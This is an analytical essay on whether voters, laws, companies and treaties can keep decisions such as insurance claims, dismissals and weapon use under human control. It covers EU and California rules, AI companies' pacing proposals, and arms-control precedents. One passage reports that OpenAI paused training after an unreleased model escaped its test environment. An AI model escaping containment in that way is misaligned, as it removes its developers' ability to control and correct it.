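The explanation is that voters can follow only a few subjects at once, and politicians fear voters only on those subjects. A later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021), adds that groups with less money can win if they get the media to cover their cause. Swiss companies, for instance, lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay even though they were united. They won a vote on inheritance tax after presenting the tax as a threat to small and medium-sized firms.

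Suppose that 79% of voters want a person to decide insurance claims, hardly any of them follow the subject, and insurers are opposed. If Gilens and Page are right, the majority's support makes no difference, and the outcome depends on the affluent and the insurers. Their critics' evidence suggests that majority support makes a law more likely, though it would still be more likely to fail than to pass within four years. Culpepper would expect the insurers to win until a scandal puts their decisions in the news, after which they could lose quickly.

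All three theories predict little legislation at first, so the absence of a law is weak evidence for any of them. Their predictions differ more once people are angry, because only Culpepper's theory predicts that public attention itself should weaken business. It also implies that when a law does pass, companies should have more influence over its definitions, exceptions and starting dates than over the vote, because voters may notice the vote but not those details.

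### Laws that reserve decisions for people

Four laws in Europe and California show how differently legislators can reserve something for people.

| Law | What has to stay human | Who enforces it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions | Data protection authorities and courts | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight of "high-risk" AI, including the ability to override it | National market surveillance authorities | December 2027 for most listed uses |
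| California's SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing care on medical grounds | State health-plan and insurance regulators | January 2025 |
| California's SB 947 | Disciplining or dismissing a worker | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | July 2027 |

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them seriously. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put her case to a human and contest the result. A health insurer would normally need explicit consent, because the law further restricts the use of medical data. With that consent, the insurer could send out refusals decided by AI and have a person review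 only the ones patients dispute.

European courts have made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign each one. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, because Uber hadn't shown that its staff's part in the decision was more than symbolic. In December that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to accept or refuse a customer. Both courts considered who had real authority over the decision, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, and not just who had formal authority.

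Enforcement has had mixed results. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly over its automated management of couriers, and another €5 million in 2024 over similar problems, so the first fine evidently didn't stop them. Nobody has counted how many decisions people still make in Europe because of Article 22, and court records don't include companies that avoid a lawsuit by keeping a competent reviewer.

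Article 14 of the AI Act is more about how companies build AI than about who decides. High-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, must let a person understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But the Act sets no minimum time per case, so an employer could let recruiters override the system while giving each of them 500 applications a day to review. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices for health insurance but doesn't mention private insurers' decisions on claims.

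The EU has postponed the application of Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, had called for a two-year pause. The delay fits what Culpepper's theory would predict about starting dates, but it also had a practical reason, because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Because of the delay, there is no evidence yet of whether Article 14 works.

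### Doctors' decisions in California

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, covers almost exactly the case of the imaginary insurer. AI may help review requests for treatment and may approve them, but it may not refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that the care is medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the patient's own medical history and her doctor's recommendation.

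The requirement to consider the patient's history matters because a doctor can sign a refusal with very little review. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. Nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds, so a regulator with access to time records could catch a Californian insurer whose doctors decided claims that quickly. Without those records, the regulator would face the same problem as the auditor.

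There is little public evidence so far on whether the law has changed anything. Researchers could get some by comparing the plans it covers with those it doesn't. Plans in which employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves are exempt, because federal law shields them from most state insurance rules. The same insurance company often administers both kinds of plan. If the law works, refusals should have become rarer or more accurate after January 2025 in the covered plans, relative to the exempt ones. If both kinds changed similarly, either the law had no effect or the company changed its procedure for all its plans.

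### A veto and a signature

In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. According to HR Dive, Newsom shared the concern about unregulated decisions but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that use even harmless tools.

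The same senator, Jerry McNerney, returned with a narrower bill, the California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026). His office said it would be the first such law in the country (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). The Senate passed it 28–10 and the Assembly 53–14, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. The bill's restrictions start on 1 July 2027.

According to an analysis by a committee of the California Assembly, the bill also requires independent corroboration when employers use such systems for decisions that affect a worker's livelihood. A warehouse manager who wants to dismiss someone for a low productivity score could not just sign off on the decision. He would need some other evidence, perhaps from a supervisor who had watched her work. The bill also bans some systems, including those that try to predict workers' behaviour, and protects workers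 from retaliation. But state officials and public prosecutors enforce it, so a dismissed worker may depend on one of them to take up her case.

Over the year, public opinion about AI had barely moved, but the unions had found a way to put pressure on Newsom, who is expected to run for president. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that union leaders told Newsom his record on nine AI bills would affect their support, and he signed seven. The narrower wording probably helped too, but one bill isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

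The unions' leverage came from a politician's need for their members' money, work and votes, not from the threat of a warehouse strike. That need would last for a while even if employers had less use for those members, but it might not last indefinitely, because people who lose their jobs usually leave their union too. The unions also didn't get everything they wanted. Newsom vetoed two AI bills that would have protected health-care workers, and Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's labour federation, afterwards described human oversight in health care as unfinished business.

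### The data centre votes

Americans have rarely voted as directly on AI as they did on 3 November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states, most of them restrictions on building data centres. The industry lost nearly all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). The campaigns were about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

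These results support Culpepper's view that business loses when people pay attention. A data centre is hard to miss, and its neighbours expect to pay for it. Inertia also favoured the voters, because a company can't build without land, power and often a local permit, and opponents only had to block construction. Local votes like these overstate national opposition, since campaigners put measures on the ballot where they expect to win. But the industry evidently couldn't win with money and good lobbyists in towns where most people had made up their minds.

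None of these votes, however, was about delegation, such as whether a person or software should decide an insurance claim or a parole application. If a town in Ohio turned down a data centre, an insurer there could still run the same AI on computers in Texas. Residents could vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills, or for it because of the jobs, whatever they thought about software deciding their claims. Enough refusals could eventually make computing scarcer and AI more expensive, which would reduce what insurers save by delegating. But that would affect all uses of AI, including those nobody objects to.

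Delegating decisions to AI doesn't require anything like a building permit, which opponents could try to block. A company can replace eighteen of its twenty examiners with AI without applying to anyone, and the town where the patient lives has no power over the company's workflow.

Supporters of human control could try a state ballot measure, which would bypass both the legislature and a reluctant governor. Judging by the Swiss votes, insurers would probably fight it by talking about longer waits and higher premiums, much as Swiss companies talked about small firms. Nobody knows how well the majority for human control would hold up against such a campaign.

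### What Americans want from Congress

Most Americans want stricter AI rules than they have. Besides the support CISSM found for government testing, a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. That question is better than most because it mentions a drawback of regulation. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view in a poll published in October, including majorities in both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

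Congress has passed no general law in response. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have the most advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards.
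- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties by doing something unintended. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

The lack of a federal law doesn't prove that Congress ignores the public. In Gilens and Page's data, even most proposals with 80% support were not adopted within four years, and these bills are new. President Trump could also veto what the new Democratic majorities pass.

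A more basic problem is that the three bills deal only with models that might be dangerous in themselves. An insurer could still use a thoroughly tested and approved model to refuse to pay for operations, and Congress could pass all three bills without reserving any civilian decision for a person. The part of current federal legislation closest to what people say they want about human control is in the defence bill, and it applies only to weapons.

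Polls may contribute to this mismatch. A legislator who reads that 80% of voters want rules on AI can satisfy them with many different laws. To find out whether voters care which one, pollsters would have to ask them to choose between specific options, such as safety tests for new models and a right to have a person decide their claim.

### What the industry spends

AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over rules that vary by state. By February 2026, Meta had put $65 million into its own committees for state elections. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.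 The companies spend less on federal lobbying. In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each.

On these figures, Leading the Future and Meta together had more than nine times as much as Anthropic gave to the other side. But both sides have other donors, and these totals predate the main campaign season, so they understate what the two sides eventually spent.

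Political spending hasn't always got companies the result they wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a measure, supported by several large technology companies, to discourage states from regulating AI. In December Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal those laws, and getting Congress to repeal them is as difficult as passing any other federal legislation. That difficulty protects the two Californian laws, but it also leaves most of the country without similar ones.

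The spending also helps show why firms delegate. Firms caught in a prisoner's dilemma should want a rule that binds all of them. Anthropic's donation is consistent with this, though stricter rules might also suit it commercially. The larger sums went to candidates who want fewer binding rules, so those donors either don't believe they are in such a dilemma or expect to win the race. The evidence is indirect, because the campaigns were mostly about the companies that develop AI. Insurers and employers, which would have to obey a law on human decisions, may disagree with the companies that sell them the software.

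### When opposition has worked

Opponents of a project have done best where the institution needed permission. The data centre companies had to ask for approval, the people they asked could see the drawbacks, and a local majority could refuse. Where an institution needs no permission, majority disapproval has had little effect until someone could take a clear rule to a body with the power to enforce it. Australian benefit claimants and Dutch parents suffered visible harm for years before a court or parliament acted. The Uber drivers had a specific article of law and a judge willing to examine what the human reviewer had actually done.

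Visible harm may be the hardest of these conditions to meet in insurance. A patient who is refused can't see whether an examiner read her file, or for how long, so even a scandalous practice can go unnoticed until an employee or a journalist reveals it. Requiring insurers to state on each refusal who reviewed the file, and for how long, would cost them little and give patients grounds to complain.

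Limiting delegation doesn't always require a large majority, either. Article 22 goes back to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and to an EU directive of 1995. Few voters were demanding either. Officials and legal experts wrote these rules with little public attention, so quiet politics can also produce limits on delegation. Culpepper notes research on Denmark, where powerful unions as well as employers benefit from deals made out of public view. Human control can therefore prevail even on subjects that voters ignore, if someone taking part in the decisions wants it.

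Majorities have so far been better at blocking construction than at keeping people in charge of decisions, but the civilian laws are too new to judge with confidence. SB 947 won't apply until July 2027, and the main part of Article 14 won't apply until December 2027. Investigators could then check which automated dismissal recommendations managers rejected and what other evidence they read before accepting the rest. If managers accept nearly all of them after reading only the score, employers will be breaking a clear California rule, and the Labor Commissioner will have to decide whether to enforce it.

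## Attempts by rivals to limit delegation together

California can set rules for every employer in the state, but no legislature can bind both the American and the Chinese armed forces, and Congress has not yet bound the AI companies. Rivals without a common lawmaker can still agree to limit delegation. If competition drives them to delegate, an agreement that covers all of them should succeed where one party's restraint fails, because none of them would lose customers or battles by holding back.

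### When an agreement holds

A party keeps an agreement if it expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Let *g* be what it gains each year by cheating before the others notice, *l* what it loses each year once they notice and stop complying too, and *T* the number of years they take to notice. If it gives each year *d* times the weight of the year before, it will keep its word when

*d*<sup>*T*</sup> ≥ *g*/(*g* + *l*).

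With the two insurers' gain of $1 million and later loss of $3 million, the right side is 0.25. If the rival notices within a year, *d* has to be at least 0.25, which almost any company would meet. If the rival needs five years, *d* has to be at least 0.76, and if it needs ten, at least 0.87. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years may not care that much about the future.

Agreements with more parties are also less likely to last. If each party has a 5% chance of breaking the agreement in a given year, independently of the others, an agreement between two parties has a 90% chance of lasting the year, one between five has a 77% chance, and one between twenty has a 36% chance.

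The formula also assumes that the other parties can still retaliate when they discover the cheating. In a race for a single prize, the cheater may already have won by then. In that case *l* is zero, and no party that values next year less than this year will comply.

### Anthropic's delay

Few companies build the most advanced AI, and some of them have begun to hold back individually. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced two such steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company delayed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will use the time to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on making AI more capable, to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better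 AI models.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, modelled the six-week pause in pretraining and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues while the training run is paused.

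The waiting period does more, if Anthropic keeps it up as AI takes over more of the research.

| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Full automation of AI research comes later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work comes later by |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. The second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The estimates measure only lost time. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems, which could make its models safer even if they arrive almost as soon.

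Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopted a 14-day wait for Anthropic alone. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors. Anthropic had made its stock market debut earlier that month. A company in a coordination game would act this way, doing a little alone and offering to do more if its rivals had to. So would a company that wanted a reputation for restraint without giving up much. If Congress took up a bill requiring a 90-day wait, how hard Anthropic lobbied for it would show which description fits.

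OpenAI has held back too. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI describes a pause in September, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

Amodei believes that good practices can also spread without an agreement. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the formula, a practice that attracts talented staff lowers *g*, so a company loses less by keeping it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which makes its rivals race harder. Recruits who want to fit in may also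 exaggerate how much they care about a practice. The mechanism also favours practices that engineers admire. A hospital patient who wants a person to decide on her operation cannot influence companies this way, because they are not trying to hire her.

### A limit measured in perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, may become relative to people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman make the argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each one. OpenAI argues that the same rules have to apply to all companies so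 that cautious ones don't fall behind.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own figures a week earlier.

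Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to work together. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could game loss, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

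In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same rate applied to the leading companies, an advance that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov doubts that the rate would be exactly the same, and says a cap could at most halve the pace, since companies would move their effort to whatever the cap didn't cover.

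The proposal meets the first condition for a stable agreement, because there are few parties, but it doesn't yet meet the others. As Constantin points out, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Amodei partly addresses checking in his essay. He wants a law that would place outside evaluators inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. They could detect a secret training run within weeks instead of years, which would make *T* very small.

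In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. Pachocki acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that publishing perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. If companies share their scores and then fail to agree on a limit, they may race harder than if they had kept the scores secret. Evaluators could reduce this danger by reporting only whether a company was above or below the limit.

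Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research than judge whether each model's safeguards are good enough. Chips and electricity are easier to measure than the quality of safeguards. But someone at METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, would rather measure perplexity than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

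The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* expects OpenAI to struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on a method. A company that is behind has little reason to accept a limit near the leader's current score, and a limit far above everyone's score would restrain nobody for years.

### Why an agreement may be illegal

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because customers then pay more for less. A joint slowdown in AI development closely resembles such an agreement. In September, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the four had coordinated to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

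AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But it would make sense for firms in a prisoner's dilemma to ask for both, since either could stop them from undercutting one another.

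The suspicion still has a basis, because a slowdown would save the companies billions of dollars in training costs and could keep newcomers from catching up, so they might want one even if it made nobody safer. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and set out how companies could hold safety talks without one. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary cooperation or give it special protection.

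Pachocki's version may avoid some of the antitrust difficulty. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt common limits on its own and commit not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Antitrust law punishes agreements more readily than similar choices that firms make separately. But if the promises are separate, no company has a claim against another that breaks its promise.

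The two insurers would face the same legal obstacle. American health insurers lost most of their special antitrust exemption in January 2021, and an agreement to have examiners decide every request would keep premiums higher than they might otherwise be. A prosecutor could cite the higher premiums, and the insurers could answer that their policyholders wanted the examiners. Lobbying together for a state law requiring human review would be much safer legally, because American courts protect joint lobbying, even by competitors.

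### Votes at the United Nations

An agreement among American companies would leave out China. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a slowdown of a few months would preserve it, but not one of several years. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably a deal with China. He thinks the United States should pause AI research now, partly to show China that it is serious. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He does support coordination with China on safety, and welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, although such a hotline would not reveal cheating.

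Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for much longer than they have discussed slowing AI. Talks in Geneva began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms with especially cruel or indiscriminate effects. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, and the General Assembly has voted on the subject every year since.

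| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Russia, India |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia, North Korea |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, United States |

The United States had supported the first two resolutions. The General Assembly majorities are even larger than those in polls on lethal force, and they have as little direct effect. The assembly's resolutions on weapons aren't binding, and in Geneva the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. No binding treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, but in September 2025, 42 countries declared the Geneva draft text ready to serve as a basis for negotiation. The experts' last scheduled session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026, ahead of a November conference to review the whole convention.

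The governments also disagree about what a ban would cover. The United States has long preferred the term human "judgment" to human "control", because "judgment" allows a commander to make one decision and then let the weapon choose its targets. China has supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but in 2022 it defined these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off and that evolve by themselves. An army could therefore delegate nearly every decision to shoot without owning such a weapon.

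Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Only two parties had to agree, and neither gave up anything it was known to be planning. The statement contained no inspections or penalties, and a breach might be discovered only after a launch. If both countries comply, it is probably because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, whatever the other side does. They would then be like insurers that value human control enough to keep it without an agreement.

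### Lasers and landmines

Governments have banned weapons before their armies used them widely. In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. China had put one on sale that year, and the United States was developing others. The United States cancelled its main programme the same month, and no army has used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

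Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. They had other ways to disable soldiers, and the protocol still let them use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A breach would also have been visible, because eye doctors could recognise the injuries. In the formula, both *g* and *T* were small. Autonomy is much more useful to an army than blinding lasers are, particularly where the enemy jams its radio signals.

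The 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines banned a weapon that armies valued. Governments that supported a ban left the deadlocked talks in Geneva and negotiated separately. More than 160 countries have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have stayed out. Parties must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and they report their progress every year. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The convention has no routine inspections, but campaigners help make up for this by publishing their own reports on who uses mines.

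The Mine Ban Treaty is a closer precedent for limits on delegation than it might seem, because it requires a person to make the decision to detonate a mine. It bans mines that the victim sets off and allows ones that a soldier fires by remote control. A Claymore mine, a small box that sprays steel balls, is therefore legal if a soldier triggers it and illegal if it has a tripwire. Most of the world's governments accepted this rule.

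Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew from the mine ban treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not let a country at war leave until the war is over. As Horowitz's survey experiments would suggest, support for the ban depended on which weapons the enemy had. The treaty kept mines out of most armies for a quarter of a century, but it failed to keep members that expected to face an army not bound by it.

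The withdrawals were at least public, because the treaty requires six months' notice, but a government could secretly stop requiring its drone pilots to approve targets.

### What an inspector could see

Nuclear treaties limited things that inspectors could count. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. A rule requiring human approval for drone strikes would be harder to verify, because a drone that waits for a pilot's approval may be physically identical to one that doesn't. The difference can be a single setting, which an army could change on 10,000 drones at once the day after the inspectors left. Wreckage shows what a drone hit, but rarely who approved the target or how long that person looked at it.

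Records would help countries verify a treaty that requires human approval of attacks. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed that armies record each attack and lodge a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The army could keep its tactics secret, and if another country later suspected a breach, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against the fingerprint. This would expose an army that edited its records afterwards, but not one that recorded false information from the start or left some attacks out. Even a genuine approval wouldn't prove that the officer had enough time to judge, unless the treaty set a minimum.

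Inspection would be easier at an insurance company. A state regulator can demand time records without revealing anything to an enemy, and patients who are refused can complain. If two insurers agreed that an examiner would spend at least five minutes on every file, a shared auditor could compare the number of decisions with the hours on the payroll. Two examiners who each work 400 minutes a day can decide at most 160 requests under that rule, so an insurer that employed only those two and made 1,000 decisions a day would be breaking it.

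### How capable AI becomes and what people decide

Most of the companies' current proposals would limit how capable AI becomes or how quickly it improves, while the Biden–Xi statement and the rule on tripwires each reserve a decision for people. Either kind of limit can exist without the other. If every AI company stopped improving its models, an insurer could still use the existing ones to decide whether to cover an operation. And a state could require a person to decide every parole case however capable AI became.

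A limit on capability can still slow delegation. In the two-insurer game, the insurers switched from human control to delegation when the software improved, even though their members' wishes stayed the same, so slower progress would delay the switch. Lifland estimates that a 90-day wait might postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by up to five months. But companies are still finding uses for models they already have, and each new use adds to what they save by delegating.

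The 14-day wait comes closest to combining the two kinds, because it keeps a new model out of one kind of work. Amodei's worst case is AI that builds its own successors without human intervention or understanding. But the wait doesn't require a person to make any particular research decision. Anthropic's researchers can keep using older models during the wait and hand the work to the new one afterward.

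AI companies have reason to prefer limits on capability to limits on use, which would lose them customers. An agreement to limit capability is also more likely to last, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, in data centres that outsiders can find, whereas millions of firms and agencies could each delegate a decision unobserved.

The few companies that supply the AI could in principle write the same limits on use into all their contracts, such as a ban on denying medical care without a doctor's review. They would face the antitrust problem again, and they would have to monitor how customers used their models, which Anthropic could not do at the Pentagon. A supplier that caught a large insurer breaking the rule would have to give up that insurer's business and trust the other suppliers not to take it.
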